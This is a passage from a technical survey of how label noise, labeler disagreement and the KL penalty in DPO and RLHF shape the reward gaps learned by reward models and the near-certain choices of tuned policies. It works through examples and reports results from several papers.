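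Correction adds a constant, a / (1 − 2a), to the force. At an assumed noise rate of 10% the constant is 0.125, and the force never falls below it, however wide the gap is. The corrected loss on a single label therefore has no lower bound. It is 0.69 at a gap of 0, −0.33 at a gap of 3 and −1.25 at a gap of 10. The exact loss has no finite best gap here either, but it levels off at −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, so the force fades as the gap widens.

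This matters most for a flipped label that the model has memorized. Smoothing limits the model's confidence in the wrong reply to 90%, while correction pushes that confidence toward 100%. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes larger updates in the wrong direction on flipped pairs. They rely on correct labels outnumbering flipped ones, so that the average update is still in the right direction.

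Their theorem bounds the trained policy's error and implies that correction needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as DPO would need with clean labels, the same factor that Im and Li found. The theorem assumes that the model's parameters and outputs stay within fixed limits, so it doesn't cover cases where the gap grows without limit.

### When the assumed rate is wrong

Suppose labelers would split 80–20 on careful reflection, so the right gap is 1.39, but 10% of the labels flip. The recorded split is then 74–26. The table shows the gap a model learns from many such labels under each loss.

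| Assumed flip rate | Smoothed loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 5% | 0.92 | 1.19 |
| 10% (true rate) | 0.81 | 1.39 |
| 20% | 0.59 | 2.20 |
| 25% | 0.49 | 3.89 |
| 30% | 0.39 | no limit |

Smoothing makes the gap too small at every assumed rate, because it moves the split closer to even after label flips have already done so. Correction recovers the right gap only at the true rate. A guess ten points too low makes the gap 0.34 too small, while a guess ten points too high makes it 0.81 too large. At an assumed rate of 26%, the implied share for A reaches 100%, which no finite gap can produce.

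The corrected gap has no upper limit once the assumed flip rate reaches the minority's share of the recorded labels, which is 20% in the running example. An unlimited gap is correct if all 100 labelers prefer A and 20 of them chose B by mistake. But if those 20 sincerely prefer B, the true flip rate is zero and the correction discards their preference. The recorded labels are the same in both cases, so the choice of a determines how much of the disagreement is treated as error.

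Developers usually choose the assumed noise rate by trial. Chowdhury and colleagues tried 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% on HH-RLHF and kept 10%, which gave the best accuracy on test pairs. A rate chosen this way need not match the actual share of mistaken labels.

### Smoothing against correction in experiments

Chowdhury and colleagues first compared the losses on a task with known answers. GPT-2-large, an early language model, completed movie reviews from their first 20 tokens, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive each review was. The researchers kept only pairs whose scores clearly differed, which left 10,000 for training, and randomly flipped 40% of the labels. The table gives the average score of the trained models' reviews after 1,000 steps of DPO, or after RLHF with a reward model trained for 1,000 steps.

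| Labels and loss | DPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, plain loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, plain loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flipped, smoothed loss | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flipped, corrected loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Correction did best in both DPO and RLHF. Smoothing did worse than the plain loss in DPO but better in RLHF. The paper doesn't mention this difference and describes the two sets of results as similar.

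The conditions are ideal for correction. The classifier always favors the same reply in a pair, so there is no sincere disagreement that correction could wrongly remove. The flips are random, the experimenters know how many there are, and they make each unanimous preference look like a 60–40 split. With the rate set to 40%, correction restores the target to 100%, while smoothing lowers it to 52%.

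On HH-RLHF, where the flip rate is unknown, correction still led, but by less. The tuned Llama-2-7B improved its win rate over the starting model by 51.2% with correction, compared with 45.8% with plain DPO and 39.2% with smoothing. All the assumed flip rates were 10%, the value that had worked best for correction, so a rate tuned for smoothing might have narrowed the difference.

Later comparisons are less favorable to correction. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) flipped up to 40% of the labels in two datasets and trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on them. On UltraFeedback, smoothing gave the higher win rate at every flip rate, by roughly 9 to 11 points once labels were flipped, but correction ranked more test pairs correctly at flip rates below 40%. On the other dataset, a cleaned version of HH-RLHF, correction had the higher win rate at flip rates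 of 10%, 30% and 40%, and smoothing at 0% and 20%. The flips depended on features of the replies, so a correction that assumes one rate for all pairs could not undo them exactly.

Smoothing has not reliably improved on the plain loss either. When Cho and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback without flipping any extra labels and tested each on seven sets of prompts, smoothed DPO did worse than plain DPO in 18 of the 21 comparisons.

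### Two early assumptions about labelers

Assuming a noise rate dates back to the start of modern RLHF. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They assumed a 10% chance that the labeler answers uniformly at random. A random answer matches the labeler's preference half the time, so this amounts to a 5% flip rate. They made this assumption because people make some errors even when one clip is far better than the other, whereas the Bradley–Terry model implies that the error rate approaches zero as the gap grows.

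They put the assumption into the predicted choice, as in the exact loss above:

P(record favors A) = 0.05 + 0.9 × σ(r(A) − r(B))

This tends to widen the gap. To predict the 80% in the running example, σ must be 0.75/0.9 = 0.833, so the gap is ln 5, or 1.61, instead of 1.39. The prediction can't exceed 95%, so the loss from one mistaken label can't exceed −ln 0.05, or 3.0. A careless answer on an obvious pair therefore can't keep the gap small as it would under the plain loss.

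Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to a constant standard deviation before training the agents on them, which cancels any uniform widening of the gaps. The assumption still changes the gaps' relative sizes, because it widens the gap of a 90–10 pair by 29% and that of a 60–40 pair by only 11%. They tested several parts of their method by removing them one at a time, but they did not test this assumption. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that they never explained the choice of 10%, and fits the constant to the data instead.

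*Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) replaced human labels for harmlessness with labels from a language model. The model read a conversation, two replies and a written principle, and picked the less harmful reply as a multiple-choice answer. Its probabilities for the two answers, such as 70% for A and 30% for B, served as a soft label. Soft labels worked much better than labels rounded to 0 or 1, and Bai and colleagues suspect this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

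When Bai and colleagues had the labeling model reason step by step before answering, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1 and were no longer well calibrated. The model had usually picked an answer in its written reasoning, so its final answer was almost certain. They therefore limited the probabilities to a fixed range. Limiting them to 20–80% improved the results slightly and 40–60% improved them further, so they used 40–60%.

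Limiting a near-certain label to 60% is the same as smoothing it with an assumed flip rate of 40%. The best reward gap for such a pair is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, compared with 4.60 for a 99% label. The limit makes the reward model's preferences much weaker but doesn't change how it ranks the replies.

Bai and colleagues report that without the limit, the tuned models learned to give "more extreme responses". They also list the choice of labels among several strategies that seemed to make the replies more diverse and better. Both observations are qualitative, and the paper does not measure diversity. Models tuned on AI labels were "virtually never evasive" about sensitive requests, so training on near-even labels did not make them avoid taking a position.

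### Estimating noise for each labeler or pair

A single assumed rate treats a careful labeler like a careless one and an obvious pair like a close one. Several newer methods estimate the noise during training instead. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, give each labeler a reliability η, the probability that a label from that person is correct. The chance that a particular label is correct is then

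w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

where p is the probability that the current model gives to the recorded choice. The label counts as w of a vote for the recorded choice and 1 − w of a vote against it. After each batch of data, the method moves a labeler's reliability toward the average w of that person's labels.

Suppose η is 0.9 in the running example. An untrained model has p = 0.5 for every label, so w is 0.9 and the target for A is 0.74, as in smoothing. As the model comes to favor A, w rises for A labels and falls for B labels. The process settles when the model predicts 0.875 for A, as in correction. By then w is 0.98 for A labels and 0.56 for B labels, so the target is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.56), or 0.875 before rounding.

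Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones if the model's predictions already match labelers' true preferences, but in practice the model has to learn those preferences from the same labels. A labeler with unusual but sincere tastes often contradicts the model, so the method can underestimate that person's reliability. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified labelers, Cao and colleagues found a reliable majority and a sizable minority whose labels the method gave less weight. The estimates don't show how many people in that minority were careless and how many disagreed sincerely.

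*RE-PO* raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares replies with reference answers. Adjusted for reply length, Mistral-7B's win rates were 28.5% with plain DPO, 29.7% with smoothing, 28.1% with robust DPO and 35.5% with *RE-PO*. Much of that gain depended on starting the reliability at 0.9, since starting values of 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55 gave 30.9% to 31.4%. In later tests by Cho and colleagues, covering 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, *RE-PO* won an average of 49.2% of comparisons with plain DPO.

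Cho and colleagues' own method, *PLC-DPO*, allows for ties, where neither reply is clearly better, as well as correct and flipped labels. It compares each pair's DPO margin, m, with the running average over all pairs. A margin well above average counts as evidence of a correct label, one well below average as evidence of a flip, and one near the average as evidence of a tie. The loss then mixes three terms in proportion to this evidence. The first widens the margin, the second reverses it, and the third, log(1 + e^|m|), shrinks it toward zero.

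*PLC-DPO* won 60.5% of comparisons with plain DPO on average over the same 57 combinations, five points more than the next-best method. When the researchers raised the share of flipped labels from 5% to 30%, the weight on the flip term rose from 0.27 to 0.47. The weight overstates the share of flips, which is unsurprising because the method judges each margin against the average, and some margins are always below average. Cho and colleagues caution that the weights are training signals and not an audit of the labels.

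The tie term is the part of *PLC-DPO* that could turn disagreement into indecision, but its weight rose only slightly when human labelers disagreed. On MultiPref, the weight averaged 0.081 for pairs on which labelers were unanimous, 0.090 for pairs on which they disagreed and 0.100 for pairs that most of them called a tie. The term had more effect on artificial ties. The method's lead over plain DPO grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points as the researchers replaced up to 30% of the training pairs with pairs of equally rated replies.

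Confidence-aware smoothing links labelers' disagreement to the model's indecision more directly. *Enhancing Language Model Alignment* (Huang, Sharma and Mao, 2024) groups pairs by how confident the model is and sets each group's smoothing rate to the share of its labels that contradict the model's favored reply. For pairs that split 80–20, the rate settles at 20%, so the target is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 and the gap is 0.75. This smoothing reduces the gap from 0.41 to 0.08 for a 60–40 pair and from 4.60 to 3.90 for a 99–1 pair.

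Contested pairs therefore lose most of their gap while near-unanimous pairs keep most of theirs, the reverse of what random flips do. But the model no longer matches the labelers, since it predicts 68% where they split 80–20. The method beat DPO on language models with 7 and 15 billion parameters in head-to-head comparisons judged by GPT-4 and by a reward model.

Xu and colleagues predict a separate flip rate for each pair of replies from the replies' lengths, how improbable they are under the model, and the gap between the model's scores for them. They put this rate into the exact loss, so training can reverse a label when its predicted flip rate exceeds 50%. With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, Pythia-1B ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, against 54.1% for the next-best method. The simulation favored the method because the flips followed the same kind of formula that the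 method fits, and human mistakes may be harder to predict.

### Sampling temperature, variety and calibration

These papers mainly report win rates, average rewards and ranking accuracy, and no paper reports output entropy or calibration for the tuned language models. A win rate can rise because a model's replies are better, whether or not they are more varied. Cho and colleagues generated replies by always taking the most likely next token, which gives the same reply to a given prompt every time and hides any change in randomness.

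Chowdhury and colleagues came closest to testing randomness when they varied the sampling temperature. Higher temperatures make less likely words more common. On the movie reviews, policies trained with the corrected losses earned the highest average reward across the temperatures they tried. This could happen if correction concentrated the policy on positive reviews, but also if it improved the policy without making it less varied.

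After 1,000 steps of DPO, the smoothed model's reviews had a mean reward of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 0.37, about what you would get if one review in six scored 0 and the rest scored 1. The corrected model's reviews had a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation that rounds to zero. Apparently the smoothed model still wrote some negative reviews, while the corrected model wrote almost none. The figures pool many prompts, so they don't show whether the smoothed model gave mixed answers to the same prompt or consistently failed on some prompts.

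The nearest evidence on calibration concerns other parts of the process. Bai and colleagues found the labeling model's probabilities reasonably well calibrated, but they did not check the model tuned on its labels. Huang and colleagues measured the quality of predicted probabilities only in simulations of logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with few examples relative to the number of parameters. A smoothing rate equal to the true minority share gave a lower average loss on new data than no smoothing. Smoothing biases every prediction toward 50%, but it also reduces the influence of chance patterns in the labels, and with so little data that benefit outweighed the bias.

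## Whether reward models notice that labelers are split

Noise correction treats some minority votes as errors. A reward model could instead learn which pairs of responses people disagree about, so that later training could handle those pairs differently. Ordinary preference labels make this hard because very different populations can produce the same votes.

### Two readings of 80%

When a Bradley–Terry model gives A an 80% chance of beating B, it could mean that each labeler would choose A four times out of five, or that four out of five labelers would always choose A. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* derives the formula by assuming that each labeler's choices are fixed but biases vary between labelers, and notes that randomness within each comparison leads to the same formula.

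The pairwise loss is the same whether a split vote comes from real disagreement or from noise, because it depends only on how many votes each reply gets. With 80 votes for A and 20 for B, the loss is lowest in both cases when A's reward is 1.39 higher than B's.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no method, including a different loss, can separate the two readings if the labels are anonymous and every labeler has to pick a side. They also consider labelers who have no preference and choose at random because they have to answer. If 60 labelers prefer A and 40 toss a coin, the expected split is 80–20 even though nobody prefers B.

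| Who the labelers are | Two different people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A 80% of the time | 32% | 32% |
| 80% always choose A, 20% always choose B | 32% | 0% |
| 60% always choose A, 40% toss a coin | 32% | 20% |

Asking labelers the same question again therefore shows how much of the disagreement is stable. Saravanan and colleagues show that the first rate minus the second always equals τ/2, where τ is the variance between people in their average answer, with A counted as +1 and B as −1. In the second row τ is 0.64, so the difference is 32 points. The result assumes that labelers answer independently each time, so people who remember their first answer will look more settled than they are. Repeats also can't show how many people have no preference, which can be measured only if the form lets labelers say so.

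Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about reward gaps in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. With anonymous labels, standard estimation methods can't recover how much the gap varies between people, but they can if the data show which pairs of labels came from the same person. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, cite a proof that recovering the full mix of preferences requires rankings of at least three replies.

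### What labelers disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied individual labels from two datasets. For each of about 10,000 pairs of replies in MultiPref, four labelers marked a slight preference, a significant preference or a tie. For each of about 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2, three to five labelers rated both replies from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

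A pair counted as diverging if labelers disagreed about which reply was better and at least one had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. Some labelers significantly preferred one reply while others significantly preferred the other in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, so anyone who trained on it had less disagreement to learn from.

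Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
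| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both replies refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, though it is usually treated as noise. The last row covers made-up facts and broken output, which one labeler may miss and another may notice but consider minor, so even that row isn't a count of labelers' mistakes.

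The list could also understate label noise, because labelers may not have acted on the plausible reason for a split. For example, a careless vote between a long reply and a short one would look like a preference about length. Three of the researchers independently classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, and their agreement was moderate (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58).

### Reward gaps on contested pairs

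Zhang and colleagues then trained Bradley–Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, some on the majority label for each pair and others on every individual label. The table shows the average probability each model gave to the reply it scored higher, on held-out pairs where labelers agreed.

| Labelers' verdict | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
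|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the better reply | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Mostly called it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

When labelers disagreed about which of two replies was better, the reward models favored one about as strongly as when labelers agreed on a winner. This was true even of models trained on every label.

The researchers also trained a model to predict HelpSteer2 ratings directly. When trained on aggregated labels, it gave the two replies scores that differed by an average of 1.57 points on agreed pairs, 1.22 on diverging pairs and 0.86 on ties. Among diverging pairs, the average gap was wider, at 1.34, when labelers significantly preferred opposite replies. Perhaps very different replies draw strong votes on both sides and also receive very different scores.

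A more direct test is whether a small reward gap identifies a divisive pair. The usual measure is AUROC, which here is the probability that a random divisive pair has a smaller gap than a random non-divisive pair, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Every model that gave each reply a single score did slightly worse than chance, at 0.44 to 0.49. Training on all labels instead of the majority vote changed the figure from 0.46 to 0.44 on MultiPref and left it at about 0.48 to 0.49 on HelpSteer2.

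Disagreement therefore seems to have made these models less confident overall. On MultiPref, confidence fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed pairs and from 0.66 to 0.58 on ties. These drops correspond to the reward gap shrinking from about 1.32 to 0.71 on agreed pairs and from 0.66 to 0.32 on ties. Both gaps shrank by about half, much as they would if a fifth to a quarter of the labels had been flipped at random. Accuracy on individual labels hardly changed, falling from 66.3% to 64.8% on MultiPref and from 68.3% to 67.8% on HelpSteer2.

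This result is compatible with the theory for a single pair, where the loss pulls the gap toward the labelers' split. On a new pair, a model has to predict from the text alone whether people will disagree. If it can't, its best option is to lower its confidence on all pairs to match the average level of agreement. A small gap can also mean either that everyone finds the replies equally good or that half the labelers strongly prefer each one.

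Training can also give contested pairs less influence. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues estimate each labeler's reliability and give more weight to pairs with greater consensus. They report better alignment than widely used RLHF methods. But they aim to recover one underlying preference rather than teach the model that people differ.

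### Language models as judges

Zhang and colleagues also had a language model judge the same kinds of pairs, and measured how often it named a winner.

| Labelers' verdict | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the better reply | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Significantly preferred opposite replies | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge picked a winner less often when labelers saw a tie, so it could withhold a verdict. But on MultiPref, it picked one as often when labelers diverged as when they agreed. On the contested MultiPref pairs where one reply complied with a request and the other refused, it favored the compliant reply 68.4% of the time and the refusal 18.4%. If developers use a judge like this to label training data, much of the human disagreement never reaches the reward model.

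### Predicting a spread as well as a score

A reward model can represent disagreement more directly if it predicts a range of scores for each reply. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proposed a model that gives each reply a mean score μ and a standard deviation s. The predicted chance of choosing A is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

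where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability given to each recorded choice. A model can predict 80% for A if A's average lead is 0.84 and the denominator is 1, or if the lead is 3.37 and the denominator is 4. The second case describes much stronger feelings on both sides, but the votes for that pair look the same.

Zhang and colleagues made better use of their labels by training on the strength of each preference. They counted a score difference within 0.5 of zero as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. In the first case above, about 25% of labelers would significantly prefer A and 1% would significantly prefer B. In the second, 68% and 11% would, so graded labels can distinguish the two cases. They also allowed the two replies' scores to be correlated during training,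 with a stronger correlation when many labelers called the pair a tie.

Another model, trained on HelpSteer2, predicts the share of labelers who would give a reply each rating from 1 to 5. A reply counts as divisive if the model predicts that ratings of 1 and 5 are both likely.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
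| Mean and variance, choices only | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, graded preferences | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Distribution of ratings | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.65 |

The text of a pair evidently contains some information about whether people will disagree, and single-score models don't use it. But the signal is weak. Even the best model would rank a divisive pair as more divisive than another pair only 65% of the time.

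A predicted spread also doesn't show why the labels vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input, including the labeler's identity, instructions and momentary errors. A model could therefore predict a wide spread because people hold firm but opposite views, or because each person's judgment wavers.

They tested their approach on HH-RLHF, where some labelers chose the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. The model was not told which criterion applied. They measured r², the share of variation in scores that the text explains. It was 0.89 when they trained the mean-and-variance model on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 when they trained it on the harmlessness labels, and 0.53 when they trained it on both. The lower figure correctly indicated that something outside the text was influencing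 the choices.

The spread can also change which reply ranks first. Siththaranjan and colleagues used prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one. A standard reward model did so on 25.1% of prompts. A model trained on the same combined data to predict a full distribution of scores did so on 32.1% when they compared average scores. Comparing the 1st percentile of each distribution instead lowered the rate to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

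Comparing replies by their low points penalizes those that some labelers would strongly reject. This could let disagreement make a model more cautious, but developers have to add the rule themselves. The experiment also tested only the reward models' rankings and did not tune a chatbot on them.

### How pooled votes rank the replies

Ordinary reward models have no separate measure of disagreement, but disagreement still affects which replies they rank highest. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ranking follows the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited labels, an equal number of comparisons for every pair of replies, and a model that can give each reply any score.

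*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves that the scores that minimize the loss rank replies by their actual average win rates. If a reply's predicted average win rate is below its actual one, raising its score lowers the loss, so at the minimum the two rates are equal for every reply. A reply with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate, so it must also have a higher actual one.

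With only two replies, this is the same as a majority vote, and A wins the running example 80–20. A third option can change the result. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which three people rank blue first, red second and green third, while two rank red first, green second and blue third. Across all pairwise choices, red wins seven times, blue six and green two, so red comes first even though three of the five people prefer blue to red.

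The Bradley–Terry scores that best fit these votes put red 0.31 above blue. A reward model with these scores would predict that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when only 40% do, so it would get the majority preference backwards rather than just lose confidence because of the split. If the five people had identical tastes with the kind of noise the Bradley–Terry model assumes, three scores could reproduce all the vote shares exactly. A poor fit can therefore be a sign of differing tastes, but not a reliable one, because random label flips can also make the score gaps inconsistent.

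Many developers reduce each pair to its majority label before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many majority contests they win. Majority labels discard the size of every split, but in this case the majority's first choice, blue, ranks first because most people prefer it to each of the other colors.

The Borda count tends to favor replies that many people find acceptable over those that divide opinion. Halpern and colleagues note the classic criticism that this rewards blandness. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO follows the same ranking and give an example with three equal groups of readers. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count.

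In that example, pooling ranks the medium summary, which is the compromise, only slightly above the others. With the rewards Shirali and colleagues assume, it wins just 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative, so the reward gap is close to zero. In the running example, the mixed reply C can't win any votes, because no labeler judged it.

The ranking can even depend on how often each reply appears in the comparisons. Shirali and colleagues estimated preferences from 1,519 Pew Research Center opinion survey questions, then kept those preferences fixed and varied how often each answer was compared with the others. This could change the Borda ranking on 306 questions and the top answer on 136 of them.

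Votes also don't measure how much each side has at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college, so the reward model learns to score that information low. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but deprives low-income students of advice they badly need. The researchers prove that comparisons alone, however many there are, can't in general identify the reply with the highest average benefit.

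### Who does the labeling

A dataset's recorded split also depends on who labels it. In MultiPref, two of the four labels for each pair come from ordinary crowdworkers and two from screened experts. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared the two groups on the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs, counting a tie as a verdict, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

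The second figure isn't strong evidence that experts and crowdworkers want different things. Suppose both groups preferred A to B by 80–20 on every pair. Two random labelers would both choose A 64% of the time and both choose B 4% of the time. Among the pairs where each group agreed internally, the groups would then choose opposite winners 11% of the time by chance (2 × 0.64 × 0.04 / 0.68²). Two matching votes are too few to establish a consensus. Across the dataset, the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs.

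Jha's tests of language-model judges are better evidence of a systematic difference. Three open-weight models agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Chance differences between samples from the same population would not produce such a consistent gap, but its cause is unknown. The same judges reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs when Jha swapped the order of the two replies, so a clear verdict may not reflect a stable preference.

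The choice of labelers had little effect on average scores. Six models ranked in the same order whichever group's labels Jha used, because many of the differences between the groups canceled out. Jha expects reward models to be more sensitive to the choice because they learn from individual pairs, but did not train any to check.

Inconsistent labelers can shift the average rating as well as add noise. Ghafouri and colleagues analyzed PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the labelers gave ratings 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. A reward model trained on everyone's ratings would therefore learn a more permissive standard than one trained only on the more consistent half.

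Strict labelers may look consistent partly because people who rate almost every prompt near 100 have little room to contradict themselves, so their consistency doesn't make their standard correct. Developers couldn't easily screen out inconsistent labelers in advance, since demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the variation in consistency.

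## How policy tuning turns a small reward gap into a near-certain choice

Even when a reward model correctly predicts that 80% of labelers prefer A, the tuned model may give A every time. How often it gives A depends on the reward gap, the reference model's starting probabilities and the penalty strength, β. At common values of β, a modest gap makes the choice almost certain.

### The ideal policy under the penalty

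For one prompt, the objective of RLHF is to maximize

Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

where the sum runs over every possible reply y. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, set out the solution, which earlier work had already found:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the total of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this policy is the best one, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

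r(y) = β log(π\*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Substituting this into the objective reduces it to

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The policy can't affect Z, which depends only on the rewards and the reference model. The KL term is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π\* are identical, so π\* gives the highest possible value.

The ratio between two replies is simpler, because Z cancels:

odds of A over B = (π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

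DPO is designed to reach the same policy. Subtracting B's reward from A's in the reward formula also cancels Z and leaves the DPO margin m. Fitting m to the labels is therefore the same as fitting a reward gap to them, except that it produces the policy directly. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt, as long as the reference model gives every reply a nonzero probability.

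The formula describes the end point of perfect training. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) point out in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that developers don't always include the penalty and rarely train to convergence, so real policies tend to stay fairly close to where they started.

### Eighty percent, or a million to one

In the running example, the reference model gives A and B equal probability and the reward gap is ln 4, so the odds of A are 4 to the power 1/β. At β = 1, the odds are 4 to 1, and the policy gives A 80% of the time, as often as the labelers would. At β = 0.1, the odds are 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization, where the same gap would give odds of 16 to 1.

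The table adds random label flips, using the shrunken gaps that many noisy labels produce.

| Flip rate | Share of A at β = 1 | Entropy (bits) | Share of A at β = 0.1 | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 0.72 | 99.9999% | 0.00002 |
| 10% | 74% | 0.83 | 99.997% | 0.0005 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.90 | 99.95% | 0.007 |
| 30% | 62% | 0.96 | 99.3% | 0.06 |
| 40% | 56% | 0.99 | 91.8% | 0.41 |

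With 30% of labels flipped, the odds at β = 0.1 fall from a million to one to about 134 to one, but a user would still have to ask more than a hundred times to have a good chance of seeing B. For this pair, flipping 30% of the labels has the same effect as multiplying β by 2.8.

The penalty is so weak here because it is bounded. A policy that always gives A has a KL divergence of only ln 2, or 0.69, from an even reference model. At β = 0.1 the penalty is therefore 0.07, while moving from an even mixture to always giving A raises the average reward by 0.69. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward still rises by 0.24. At β = 1 with no labels flipped, the penalty for always giving A would equal the 0.69 gain in reward, so the policy does better by giving A 80% of the time.

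Small changes to the probability of each token can greatly change the odds between two replies, because a language model's probability for a whole reply is the product of its probabilities for the tokens in it. If replies A and B are each 100 tokens long, making every token of A 7% more likely and every token of B 7% less likely shifts the odds toward A by a factor of about a million.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same closed form to argue that the penalty prevents collapse, because every reply the reference model could produce keeps a nonzero probability. This is true, but the probability can still be very small, such as one in a million.

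### An exact tie

If the reward gap is zero, exp(0) is 1, so the policy keeps the reference model's proportions whatever the value of β. The running example stays at 50–50 only because it started there. If the reference model gave A 95% of the time, the tuned policy would too. So when half of all labels are flipped and every learned gap is zero, the ideal policy is the same as the reference model rather than a uniform choice among replies.

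Policy tuning can produce a near-certain choice even when there is no reward gap. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to produce a random number that was either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was correct, and anything else earned 0. With the usual objective, all but one run across a range of penalty strengths ended up producing only one of the numbers. In most cases it was 1, which the starting model already favored.

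The closed form explains why training doesn't promote the rarer number, but not why it disappears, and still less why a few runs apparently settled on 2. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a process that could account for this. They study training that maximizes average reward with no penalty term. In an idealized version of it, the ratio of two replies' probabilities changes as follows:

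rate of change of log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

The advantage, a, is a reply's reward minus the policy's current average reward. Suppose two good replies earn 1 and have probabilities of 60% and 30%, and a bad reply earns 0 and has a probability of 10%. The average reward is 0.9, so both good replies have an advantage of 0.1. The more likely one gets a push of 0.06 (0.6 × 0.1) and the other gets 0.03 (0.3 × 0.1), so the first reply's lead grows even though their rewards are equal. This happens only because the bad reply lowers the average. If all replies earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the probabilities would not change.

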